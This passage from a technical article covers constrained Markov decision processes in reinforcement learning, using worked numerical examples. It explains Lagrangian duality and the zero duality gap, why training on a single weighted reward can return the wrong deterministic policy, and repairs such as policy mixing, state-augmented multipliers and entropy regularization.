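The policy can take any action in states with no visits under x. Once the action probabilities are fixed, the flow constraints become a system of linear equations for the total visits to each state, which has only one solution because γ < 1. The policy's actual visit totals satisfy the same equations, so they equal those of x.

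Using the history therefore does not help in a CMDP. The occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy also satisfies the flow constraints, so some memoryless policy has the same visit frequencies and hence the same expected reward and cost.

The CMDP is now a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximize Σ x(s, a)r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a)c(s, a) ≤ d, the flow constraint for every state, and x(s, a) ≥ 0

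Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) call this reformulation well known, and lecture notes titled *Linear programming formulation* present it for the problem of minimizing one cost while limiting another. Standard solvers can handle the reformulated problem when there are few enough states and actions to list. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states to list, which is one reason to want a version of the problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve.

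Like the single reward r − λc, the linear program requires reward and cost to have the same discount factor. The blog post cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard when there are m states and 2m − 1 constraints that each use a different discount factor. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist for such problems.

### Mixing policies and the supporting line

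J_R is linear in the visit frequencies but generally not even concave in the action probabilities. An example is the earlier variant in which the agent can either stop for a reward of 5 or enter the two-action problem. A bold policy always enters and chooses the fast action, earning a reward of 10 at a safety cost of 1. A cautious policy always stops, but would choose the safe action if it entered.

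Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives an agent that enters half the time and, once inside, goes fast half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 6. If J_R were concave in the policy, this reward would be at least 7.5, the average of their separate expected rewards.

Averaging the two policies' visit frequencies works better. Stopping and entering each get a frequency of 0.5, the fast action gets 0.5 and the safe action gets 0. Dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state gives a policy that enters half the time and always takes the fast action once inside, because only the bold policy ever enters. Its reward is 7.5 and its safety cost is 0.5, which are exactly the averages of the two policies' values.

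The same construction works for any two policies, since averages of non-negative solutions to the flow constraints are also solutions. Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. If two points are attainable, so is every point on the line segment between them, so the attainable region is convex.

The trade-off curve, R*(d) plotted against d, is therefore concave. An equal mix of the best policies for two thresholds has a cost no higher than the average of the thresholds and a reward equal to the average of the two optima, so the curve never lies below the straight line between any two of its points. The curve also never falls as d increases, because a looser limit permits every policy that a tighter one does.

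At any point on a concave curve, apart from possible trouble at its ends, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call its slope at threshold d λ*. Every policy's point then lies on or below the line:

J_R(π) ≤ R*(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d)

Moving the last term to the left gives:

J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ R*(d)

This holds for every policy, so D(λ*) ≤ R*(d). Every weight satisfies D(λ) ≥ R*(d), so D(λ*) = R*(d) and the duality gap is zero. The slope λ* cannot be negative, because the curve never falls. The lecture notes *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* use the same picture to show that multipliers exist in convex optimization generally. With several costs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with one slope for each cost.

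In the two-action example, the attainable points form the segment from (0, 4) to (1, 10). The line through this segment has slope 6 and touches every policy's point, including (0.3, 5.8).

### The weight as a price

The slope of the trade-off curve measures how much extra reward a slightly looser limit would allow. *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, an online tutorial, derives this result for smooth problems and notes that economists call the slope the shadow price. In the two-action example, raising d from 0.3 to 0.35 allows the fast action in another 5% of runs, which raises the expected reward by 6 × 0.05 = 0.3.

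λ* depends on the alternatives as well as on the costly action itself. In the variant where the agent can stop for a reward of 5, going fast adds only 5 to the reward, so λ* falls from 6 to 5. A designer who reuses a weight in another environment assumes that a unit of cost adds the same reward in both.

The optimal weight λ* is not unique where the curve has a corner. In the two-action example, the limit has no effect above d = 1, so λ* is 0 there. At d = 1 the slope changes from 6 to 0, and any weight from 0 to 6 minimizes D.

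The linear program produces the price as well. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first, and the two have the same optimal value whenever either has a finite one. Here the dual has a variable V(s) for each flow constraint and λ for the cost limit:

minimize Σ μ(s)V(s) + λd

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0

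For a fixed λ, the lowest V that satisfies the constraints is the optimal value function for the weighted reward r − λc, so the objective equals D(λ). Minimizing D(λ) over λ gives the lowest bound. In the two-action example, the program minimizes V + 0.3λ subject to V ≥ 10 − λ and V ≥ 4, which gives V = 4, λ = 6 and a total of 5.8.

Brooks and Geoffrion used linear programming to search for the weights. Their procedure keeps a list of the solutions found so far and finds the best random mixture of them that meets the limit. The dual variable for the limit in this small linear program becomes the next weight. If solving the weighted problem at that weight gives a better solution than the mixture's components, the procedure adds it to the list. Otherwise the mixture is optimal.

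Suppose the two-action example had a medium action, with reward 8 and cost 0.5, that was not yet on the list. The best mixture of fast and safe gives a weight of λ = 6. At that weight, fast and safe are worth 4 each, but medium is worth 8 − 6 × 0.5 = 5, so the procedure adds it to the list. The best mixture is now 60% medium and 40% safe, with a reward of 6.4 and a weight of λ = 8. At that weight, medium and safe are worth 4 each and fast is worth only 2, so the procedure stops.

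In an MDP, the items on the list would be deterministic policies, each found by an ordinary unconstrained solver. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure ends after a finite, though possibly very large, number of rounds. The final mixture needs at most one more policy than there are constraints.

Brooks and Geoffrion remark that when randomizing is legitimate and acceptable, the problem should have been written in terms of mixtures from the start. Whether it is acceptable depends on the application. According to the blog post, randomizing is probably unacceptable for autonomous driving, where someone may have to explain the car's actions.

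### Slack and the size of the weight

The trouble at the ends of the curve arises when the limit is as tight as it can be. The Slater condition excludes this case by requiring some policy π̄ that satisfies the constraint with room to spare:

J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some ξ > 0

Ding and colleagues note that solving one unconstrained MDP is enough to check whether some policy has an expected cost below d. The designer ignores the reward, finds the policy with the lowest expected cost, and compares that cost with d.

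The slack ξ also limits how large the right weight can be. Since D(λ*) is the maximum over all policies, it is at least the value of the Lagrangian at π̄:

R*(d) = D(λ*) ≥ J_R(π̄) − λ*(J_C(π̄) − d) ≥ J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ

Rearranging gives the bound:

λ* ≤ (R*(d) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

In the two-action example, the safe policy has reward 4 and slack 0.3, so the bound is (5.8 − 4)/0.3 = 6, which equals λ*. A worse choice of π̄ gives a looser bound. If there were also a useless action with reward 1 and cost 0, taking it as π̄ would give (5.8 − 1)/0.3 = 16.

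The designer does not know R*(d) in advance but can replace it with any upper bound. Ding and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, and λ* is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.5, this bound is 200. It may be far too high to use as the weight, but a training procedure does not need to search for λ* above it.

Even when no policy satisfies the constraint with slack, a finite CMDP has a zero duality gap as long as some policy satisfies the constraint, because linear programming duality does not require the Slater condition. At d = 0 in the two-action example, the constrained optimum is 4, and D(λ) equals 4 for every λ ≥ 6, so suitable weights exist but have no upper bound.

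With infinitely many actions, there may be no suitable weight. Suppose a robot picks a speed u between 0 and 1, with reward √u, cost u and a cost limit of d = 0. Standing still is the only permitted policy, and its reward is 0. For any weight λ of at least 0.5, the speed that maximizes the weighted sum is 1/(4λ²), which gives the bound D(λ) = 1/(4λ). As λ grows, the robot slows down and the bound approaches the true optimum of 0, but no finite weight makes the robot stop.

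### Continuous states and actions

Reinforcement learning researchers usually cite the theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). It covers continuous states and actions, such as joint angles and motor torques, as long as both lie in compact (closed and bounded) sets. It assumes that the reward and all costs are bounded and share a discount factor, and that the Slater condition holds. The policy may use any probability distribution over actions in each state.

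Their proof follows the argument above. Vivek Borkar had shown that occupancy measures form a convex set in this setting too, and they deduce from this that the trade-off curve is concave. A standard result from convex analysis then gives a zero gap under the Slater condition.

D depends on only one number per constraint, however many parameters the policy has. It is also convex, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, so a search for the best weight cannot get stuck in a local minimum. But evaluating D even once means solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

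Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid world where the agent could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each weighted problem exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished as training adjusted the multiplier. The gap shrank more slowly when a single policy gradient step replaced the exact solution. The grid world was small enough to solve exactly, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests how well the method works on hard problems.

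They also describe the constrained and weighted problems as equivalent, in the sense that varying the weights traces the same trade-offs as varying the thresholds. This holds for the optimal values, but a policy that maximizes the weighted objective at λ* may still violate the constraint.

In the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2019), reviewers disagreed somewhat about how much the theorem added. One objected that the Slater condition normally implies a zero duality gap by itself, so the theorem seemed to assume what it set out to prove. That implication holds for convex problems, but the constrained problem is not convex in the policy. After the authors' reply, the reviewer agreed that the result was non-trivial, but still considered the existence of a feasible policy a strong assumption because designers may set the thresholds as they like. A second reviewer had found no other work on constrained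 reinforcement learning that mentioned the duality gap.

None of the reviewers mentioned the older CMDP literature, which had already addressed the duality gap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, derived a pair of linear programs for problems with countably many states, including discounted ones, and showed that they have no duality gap under appropriate conditions. The chapter on discounted costs in his 1999 textbook, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, covers occupancy measures, the two linear programs, and the Lagrangian approach. The equality of optimal values for finite problems was therefore in a textbook two decades before the 2019 paper, which extended the result to continuous problems and brought it to a new audience.

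### Long-run averages

Discounting makes the proof easier because the flow constraints then describe exactly the visit frequencies that memoryless policies can achieve. This exact match can fail in applications that instead limit the average cost per step over an infinite run.

Suppose an agent starts in state A and at each step either stays where it is or moves between A and a second state, B. It gets a reward of 1 each time it stays in B, each step in B has a safety cost of 1, and the average cost per step may be at most 0.5. The ideal would be to spend half the time staying in A and half staying in B, without ever moving. No memoryless policy can do that, since an agent that never moves remains in A. An agent that moves with a small probability ε from either state spends half its time in B and gets an average reward of (1 − ε)/2, which approaches 0.5 as ε shrinks but never reaches it.

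Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that such missing policies do not create a duality gap. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that any state can be reached from any other under some policy, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The set of achievable frequencies may then not be convex, but it is missing only some boundary points of the set defined by the flow constraints.

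The missing points change neither optimal value. The constrained optimum stays the same because achievable frequencies come arbitrarily close to every missing point. The weighted optimum doesn't change because a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, and no corner is missing. In the example, the dual function has its minimum of 0.5 at λ = 1, and 0.5 is also the reward that policies can approach.

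As in the discounted case with finitely many states, feasibility alone is enough for a zero duality gap. Yu and colleagues need the Slater condition only to bound the multiplier. They leave open whether the result extends to environments where an early choice can permanently prevent the agent from reaching some states, such as a building with one-way doors.

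## Why the right weight can still give the wrong policy

Strong duality guarantees that the two problems have the same optimal value at λ*, but training on r − λ*c with a standard method can still produce the wrong policy. *ReLOAD* calls deploying the result of such training the scalarization fallacy, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a CMDP may have only stochastic ones. If a solver returns a deterministic policy for such a CMDP, that policy either breaks the limit or earns less reward than the limit allows.

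### Which maximizers solve the constrained problem

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the exact relation between the two problems: every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, but the reverse need not hold. The first half follows from strong duality. If π* solves the constrained problem, its reward is R*(d) and its cost is at most d, so:

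J_R(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d) ≥ R*(d) = D(λ*)

D(λ*) is the highest value any policy can reach, so π* reaches it and the inequality is an equality. Equality also requires λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0. The constrained optima are therefore exactly the maximizers that pass the earlier test, which requires a cost of at most d, and exactly d if λ* is positive. A solver for r − λ*c cannot apply this test because d does not appear in the weighted problem.

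When every constrained optimum is stochastic, the policies that maximize the weighted sum at the right weight include all the constrained optima, but also a deterministic policy that isn't one. Csaba Szepesvári says in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that there are then infinitely many maximizers, and he compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. She leaves him nothing to exploit only if she also picks each move at random with equal probability.

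In the two-action example, the weight corresponds to Bob. At λ = 6, the always-fast policy, the always-safe policy and the optimal policy, p = 0.3, all have a Lagrangian of 5.8. If λ rises to 10, the fast policy's Lagrangian falls to 10 − 10 × 0.7 = 3. If λ falls to 0, the safe policy's Lagrangian falls to 4. The p = 0.3 policy has a Lagrangian of 5.8 at every weight, because its cost equals the threshold.

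### Attained cost as a step

The next plot shows the expected cost of the policy that maximizes r − λc in the two-action example, for each weight λ:

```
cost
 1.0 |===============+
     |               |
     |               |
 0.3 |- - - - - - - -|- - - - - - - -  threshold d
     |               |
 0.0 |               +===============
     +---------------+---------------  λ
     0               6
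```

The policy always goes fast below λ = 6 and is always safe above it. A more precise weight doesn't help, since 5.999 and 6.001 give the same two policies as 5 and 7. At exactly 6, the outcome depends on details unrelated to the constraint. A solver that compares action values may take whichever action comes first in its list, and a policy gradient method stays at the p where it started.

More alternatives make the steps in cost smaller. With the medium action from the earlier example (reward 8, cost 0.5), the attained cost is 1 below λ = 4, 0.5 between 4 and 8, and 0 above 8. The threshold of 0.3 still falls between two attained costs, but the next cost above it now exceeds it by 0.2 instead of 0.7.

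In every finite CMDP, the attained cost never rises as λ grows, and a solver that returns deterministic policies can produce only finitely many different costs. A remote estimation problem, in which a receiver tracks several random processes under a resource limit, has the same structure. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) shows that the weighted problem has a deterministic optimal policy at each fixed multiplier.

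### Szepesvári's two-state problem

Szepesvári illustrates the failure with a problem in which the same weight is right for many different constrained problems. There are two states, left and right. An agent in the left state can stay there, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent in the right state has to stay there, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which offsets costs elsewhere. The expected cost may be at most 0. (His version requires a second reward to be at least 0, and the cost here is the negative of that reward.)

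The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left with probability β and stays there with probability p, then:

J_R = β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

J_C = β(1 − p) − (1 − β)

The constraint J_C ≤ 0 requires p to be at least (2β − 1)/β. For β above 0.5 this is a positive number, and since reward falls as p rises, the unique optimum is:

p* = (2β − 1)/β

Under the weighted reward r − λc, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying left is worth 0. The agent therefore always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. The right weight is λ* = 1 for every β between 0.5 and 1, although p* varies from 0 to 1 over that range:

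| Chance β of starting left | p* | Optimal reward | Always moving: reward | Always moving: cost | Always staying: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

At λ = 1, the three rows have the same states, actions, transitions and weighted rewards. They differ only in where the agent starts. An ordinary MDP solver doesn't need the starting point as an input, because an unconstrained MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. In a CMDP, the starting distribution affects how much cost the agent can incur on the left without exceeding the limit.

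The row for β = 0.51 also shows how much reward a little randomness can add. Always moving exceeds the limit by only 0.02, but the only deterministic policy within the limit earns 0.49, which is half the optimum and the lowest reward of any policy. Szepesvári notes that restricting a CMDP to deterministic policies can reduce reward by as much as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

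The example also works when future rewards and costs count. Ding and colleagues analyze it with a discount factor of 1/4 and β = 7/9, where the unique optimal policy stays left with probability 1/2. The right weight is 2, but a solver would again return a policy that always moves or always stays.

### The monitoring problem

In Szepesvári's problem, a weight that is slightly too high still gives a policy within the limit. In the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an error in either direction can break a limit. A robot moves between a base R₀ and two regions, R₁ and R₂. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Expressed as costs, this means that each step outside R₁ has a cost of 1, which may average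 at most 2/3, and the same holds for R₂.

One optimal policy chooses each available action with probability 1/2. The robot then spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which meets both requirements exactly.

Apart from a constant, the weighted reward is 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. There are three cases to consider:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot spends as much time as it can at the base, which is half of all steps. The regions share the other half, so at least one of them gets less than a third.
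- If the larger weight is above 1, the robot goes to that region and stays there forever.
- If λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step earns the same reward wherever the robot is, so all policies tie.

The right weights are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe, every policy maximizes the weighted sum at these weights, so the maximizers include the optimal policy. Finding it among them is as hard as solving the original problem.

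A deterministic policy that depends only on the current location fails whatever the weights. It always leaves the base for the same region, so a robot that starts at the base never visits the other one. A robot that can also count its steps does not need randomness. It can spend exactly a third of its time in each place by repeating a six-step patrol: base, R₁, R₁, base, R₂, R₂. One of the repairs below also replaces randomness with memory.

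### When the right weight is enough

If only one policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, it must be the constrained optimum, because the constrained optimum is always among the maximizers. In a finite MDP, a sole maximizer must be deterministic, so this happens only if a deterministic policy solves the constrained problem. For example, if the medium action is available and the threshold is d = 0.5 instead of 0.3, the medium action is the only maximizer for every weight between 4 and 8, and it is optimal and uses the whole allowance.

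Continuous actions can also make the maximizer unique. In the earlier example of a robot with speed u, reward √u and cost u, the best speed for a weight λ ≥ 0.5 is 1/(4λ²). For a limit of d = 0.25, the right weight is λ = 1, which makes the robot move at exactly 0.25. The cost falls smoothly as the weight rises, so a small error in the weight causes only a small error in the cost. Unlike in the two-action example, each increase in speed adds less reward than the one before.

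Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread, since constrained problems often have stochastic solutions while weighted problems always have deterministic ones. This is a fair conclusion for finite problems, because a threshold chosen without regard to the available policies will rarely equal the safety cost of a deterministic policy. We can't tell from their argument how common ties are when actions are continuous.

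An inactive constraint is another easy case. If the reward-maximizing policy already meets the limit, λ* is 0 and the designer can train on the reward alone. This can still produce a policy that exceeds the limit if several policies earn the highest reward at different safety costs, but a small positive weight then favours those with lower safety costs.

*ReLOAD* makes an exception for thresholds close to the lowest or highest possible cost. It supports this with an argument, which it presents as informal, about how a multiplier changes during training. Suppose total cost always lies between 0 and some maximum B. If the threshold d is 0, the cost is never below it, so the multiplier never falls, and the policy is eventually trained only to reduce cost. If d = B, the cost is never above the threshold, so the multiplier drops to 0 and the policy is trained only to increase reward. In both cases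 one signal dominates, and the problem is close to an ordinary MDP.

When the threshold is close to an extreme but not at it, one of the two possible errors is small and the other is large. In the two-action example with d = 0.02, the optimal reward is 4.12. A weight above 6 gives the safe policy, which earns 4, only 0.12 less than the optimum. A weight below 6 gives the fast policy, whose cost is 50 times the limit. At d = 0.95, the fast policy exceeds the limit by only 0.05, but the safe policy earns 4 when 9.7 is possible. A designer whose threshold is near an extreme therefore still has to know whether to err above or below λ*.

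### How much randomness a constrained optimum needs

In a finite discounted CMDP with K constraints, the earlier bound of one extra action per constraint means that some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states. The bound follows from the linear program over visit frequencies. If this program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting non-negativity constraints. The program has one flow constraint per state and K cost limits. Each visited state needs at least one action with positive frequency, which leaves at most K extra actions across all states.

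A robot with a million states and one safety limit therefore has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state, though other optimal policies may randomize in more.

The bound relies on discounting. The monitoring problem instead constrains long-run averages, and a memoryless robot that starts at the base has to randomize in all three places to satisfy two constraints. From the base, it must sometimes go to R₁ and sometimes to R₂. In each region, it must sometimes leave, or it would never visit the other, and sometimes stay, or it would spend less than a third of its time there.

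### Mixing two policies

The simplest repair for a single constraint uses the policies on both sides of the step. The designer solves the weighted problem just below λ* and just above it. This gives one policy with a cost C_high of at least d and another with a cost C_low of at most d. Before each run, the agent picks the costlier policy with probability:

q = (d − C_low) / (C_high − C_low)

The agent then follows that policy for the whole run. The expected cost is exactly d. If the weights are close enough to λ*, both policies also maximize the weighted sum at λ*, and so does their mixture, which is therefore optimal. In the two-action example, the mixing probability is q = (0.3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.3.

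When a run has several steps, flipping one coin per run differs from flipping one at every step. In the version of Szepesvári's problem with a discount factor of 1/4, the mixture picks the always-moving policy with probability 4/7. The equivalent memoryless policy moves with probability only 1/2, because an agent that stays on the left gets another chance to move at the next step. Averaging the two policies' visit frequencies, as described earlier, gives this memoryless policy.

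A mixture meets the limit only on average over runs. Someone whose run uses the policy with the higher safety cost faces that policy's full cost from start to finish. Szepesvári's earlier objection, that someone may have to explain a random choice, also applies. He notes that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the choice reproducible, but they would not explain it.

Szepesvári sketches a proof, based on work by Feinberg, that even checking whether any memoryless deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The states are the N vertices of a directed graph, and the actions are its edges. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves one chosen vertex. Starting there, a deterministic policy earns a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it returns every N steps, which requires visiting every vertex once per loop. Two constraints can force the total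 to equal this value. Finding a policy that satisfies both then requires finding a loop that visits every vertex once, which is a well-known hard problem.

### Averaging past policies

When training moves the multiplier above and below λ*, it produces policies on both sides of the step. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that an average of these policies has the right long-run reward and costs, even though the policy at any given moment may be far from optimal. The multiplier's movements determine how often each policy appears, so the designer does not have to identify the two sides or compute q.

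Their formula averages the policies themselves. When there are several states, averaging the action probabilities in each state changes the visit frequencies, as the bold and cautious policies showed earlier, so the result may have a different reward and cost. A safe way to average the policies is to draw one of the stored policies at random, follow it for a long stretch, and then draw again. In the monitoring problem, drawing only once could leave the robot in one region forever.

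The main practical difficulty is storing the past policies. Each may be a large neural network, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to keep the whole sequence of parameters. *ReLOAD* describes averaging the parameters into a single network as ineffective for deep networks, and it fails even with one parameter. Suppose the logit θ in the two-action example is 5 in 30% of past policies, which nearly always go fast, and −5 in the rest, which are nearly always safe. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = 0.30, but averaging their logits gives θ = −2, and therefore p = 0.12.

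Averages and mixtures can satisfy the constraints even when individual policies violate them, so Ding and colleagues instead aim to make the last policy converge to an optimal one.

### Putting the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose fixing this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. During training, one policy learns to choose actions from both the state and the current multipliers. It trains on many sampled combinations of the two, each with the reward weighted by its multipliers, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm works. The resulting network contains an optimal policy for the weighted reward at every weight.

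In the execution phase, the multiplier starts at 0. The agent acts for a stretch of T₀ steps, measures its average cost over that stretch and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

Here η is the step size. The agent then acts for another stretch with the new λ, and repeats this process for as long as it operates. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

In a repeated version of the two-action example, with η = 1 and λ updated after every choice, a fast action raises λ by 0.7 and a safe action lowers it by 0.3. The agent goes fast whenever λ is below 6. Starting from λ = 6.05, its next ten actions are safe, fast, safe, safe, fast, safe, safe, fast, safe and safe. The multiplier then returns to 6.05 and the pattern repeats, so the agent goes fast in exactly three of every ten choices without randomizing.

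As long as the multiplier never reaches 0, it equals its starting value plus η times the total amount by which past cost has exceeded the allowance. When this excess grows large enough, the agent switches to a more careful policy. The floor at 0 limits how much the agent's early caution can offset later excess cost.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns the sequence of actions. It assumes that the Slater condition holds for all constraints at once, that the difference between a step's cost and its threshold never exceeds some bound B, and that the average cost in each stretch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average cost. It also requires the agent to act optimally for the weighted reward at each multiplier it encounters.

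Under these conditions, the long-run average costs stay within their limits with probability 1, and the expected long-run average reward is at least the constrained optimum minus ηB²/2. A second version requires sufficiently long stretches and some further technical conditions instead of unbiased estimates, and loses a little more reward.

A smaller step size tightens the guarantee but prolongs the early violations. In the two-action example B is 0.7, so the possible loss is 0.245 for η = 1 and about 0.025 for η = 0.1. But the multiplier starts at 0 and has to rise past 6 before the agent first chooses the safe action, which takes nine fast actions in a row for η = 1 and 86 for η = 0.1. These actions don't affect the theorem's guarantee, because any finite number of early violations disappears from a long-run average. If the designer can estimate λ*, starting the multiplier near it would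 avoid most of them.

#### Experiments

In the three-place monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the procedure for 1,000 stretches of ten steps with η = 0.5. The robot kept switching between always staying in R₁ and always leaving it. Neither behaviour solves the problem, but over all the stretches the robot spent a third of its time in R₁, as required.

A primal-dual method, tested for comparison, has to relearn its policy whenever the multiplier moves. In a run of 400,000 stretches, the multiplier for R₁ passed 1 at around stretch 382,000, but the policy did not switch until around stretch 390,000. In the meantime, the multiplier kept growing and the robot fell further behind its requirement. The state-augmented policy switches immediately because it has already learned what to do at each multiplier value.

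In a larger test, the agent moved around a square area with continuous positions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The test supports the claim about constraints but provides little evidence about reward, because the agent had nothing to maximize beyond the requirements. The requirements were also loose, since they added up to only half of its time.

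This method is harder to train because the network has to learn good behaviour for a range of multipliers instead of one. The agent must also be able to measure its safety costs while in use, and its behaviour at any moment depends on what happened before. That makes its decisions easier to trace than random ones, but a passenger may still be uneasy if the car is driving fast because its previous trips were safe.

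### Whether a near miss matters

A designer might reply that a policy on the wrong side of a step is often good enough. Like Ramirez and colleagues, *ReLOAD* accepts penalties for soft requirements, where a violation causes problems such as inefficiency rather than catastrophic failure. If the threshold was a rough guess, a cost of 0.31 instead of 0.30 is unlikely to matter.

In a discounted problem with one constraint, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions. Always taking one or the other of those actions there gives two deterministic policies, both still optimal for r − λ*c. One has a safety cost of at least d, and the other has a safety cost of at most d. How far they miss the limit depends on the gap between their safety costs. Because the policies differ only in that one state, both may be very close to the limit if the agent rarely visits any particular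 state.

Even at the right weight, a solver may return a maximizer other than the constrained optimum. Suppose a car passes 100 junctions equally often and can go fast or be safe at each, and going fast at one junction adds 0.01 to the expected cost. If the reward gained per unit of cost differs from junction to junction, raising the weight λ makes the car switch to being safe at one junction after another, and the expected cost falls in steps of 0.01. If every junction offers the same gain of 6 per unit of cost, the car switches at all of them at λ = 6, and the cost drops from 1 to 0 at once. The drop is large because many junctions offer the same trade-off, which is likely in an environment built from repeated parts.

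Large misses also occur in practice. *ReLOAD* describes an experiment where a simulated walker had to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. With a standard method that adjusted the multiplier during training, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging the curves over several training runs hid this alternation and made them look stable.

When a violation is unacceptable, the designer can choose a weight slightly above λ* and accept some loss of reward. If there is only one constraint and some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, this always gives a policy within the limit, and the earlier bound limits the loss. With several constraints, raising all the weights may not help. In the monitoring problem, it makes the robot go to one region and stay there permanently.

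## How entropy and KL penalties make the solution unique

The right weight can give the wrong policy because several policies tie for the best weighted reward. Many training methods break such ties by rewarding the policy for being random (an entropy bonus) or penalizing it for moving away from a reference policy (a KL penalty). The weighted problem then has exactly one solution at each weight. At the right weight, this solution is the optimum of a slightly different constrained problem, whose objective includes the same bonus or penalty.

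### An entropy bonus in a one-step problem

The entropy of a policy measures how random its choice of action is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is 0 for a policy that always picks the same action and log 2, about 0.69, for a fair coin flip. With an entropy coefficient τ > 0, the weighted problem becomes:

maximize J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) + τH(π)

In a one-step problem, J_R and J_C are linear in the action probabilities. The entropy H is strictly concave because −p log p has a negative second derivative, −1/p. If two different policies both reached the maximum, a policy with action probabilities halfway between theirs would match their average on J_R − λJ_C and have higher entropy than their average, so it would score above the maximum. This is impossible, so there is only one maximizer.

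The corresponding constrained problem maximizes J_R + τH subject to J_C ≤ d. Averaging two policies averages their costs and gives at least the average of their regularized rewards, so the trade-off curve is still concave and the duality gap is zero under the Slater condition. As before, the constrained optimum maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, now the optimal multiplier of the regularized problem. Only one policy does this, so a solver that finds it has found the constrained optimum.

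In the two-action example, the objective is 4 + (6 − λ)p + τH(p). Its derivative is zero when 6 − λ + τ log((1 − p)/p) = 0, which gives:

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 6)/τ))

Reaching p = 0.3 takes a weight of 6 + 0.847τ, which is 6.85 at τ = 1 and 6.08 at τ = 0.1.

| Weight λ | p with no bonus | p at τ = 0.1 | p at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 5.8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 6.0 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
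| 6.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 7.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

When regularization is weak, p again falls almost in a step as λ increases. At τ = 0.1, raising λ from 6.0 to 6.2 lowers p from 0.5 to 0.12. To keep the expected cost within 0.01 of the limit, the designer needs to know λ to within about 0.05 at τ = 1, but about 0.005 at τ = 0.1.

The bonus also leads to different weights for problems that used to share one. In Szepesvári's two-state problem without the bonus, λ = 1 was the right weight for every probability of starting on the left between 0.5 and 1, although the optimal policies differed. At τ = 0.1, the right weights for probabilities of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.90 are 0.68, 1.07 and 1.21, and each weight gives the required policy.

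### What the bonus costs in reward

In the two-action example, the regularized and original constrained optima are the same, because p = 0.3 is the only policy that uses the whole allowance. They differ if the medium action (reward 8, cost 0.5) is available. The original optimum is then the earlier mix of medium and safe, which earns 6.40. At τ = 1, the regularized optimum also takes the fast action about 6% of the time and earns 6.27. At τ = 0.1, it almost never takes the fast action, and the two rewards are equal to two decimals.

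The regularized optimum has at least as high a value of J_R + τH as the original optimum. Since entropy lies between 0 and log n for n actions, the entropy bonus lowers reward by at most τ log n. For three actions and τ = 1, this bound is 1.10, much larger than the actual loss of 0.13. A small τ therefore keeps the policy close to the original target, but makes the safety cost more sensitive to errors in the weight.

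### Several steps

With several steps, the agent collects the bonus in every state it visits. The highest value attainable from each state satisfies:

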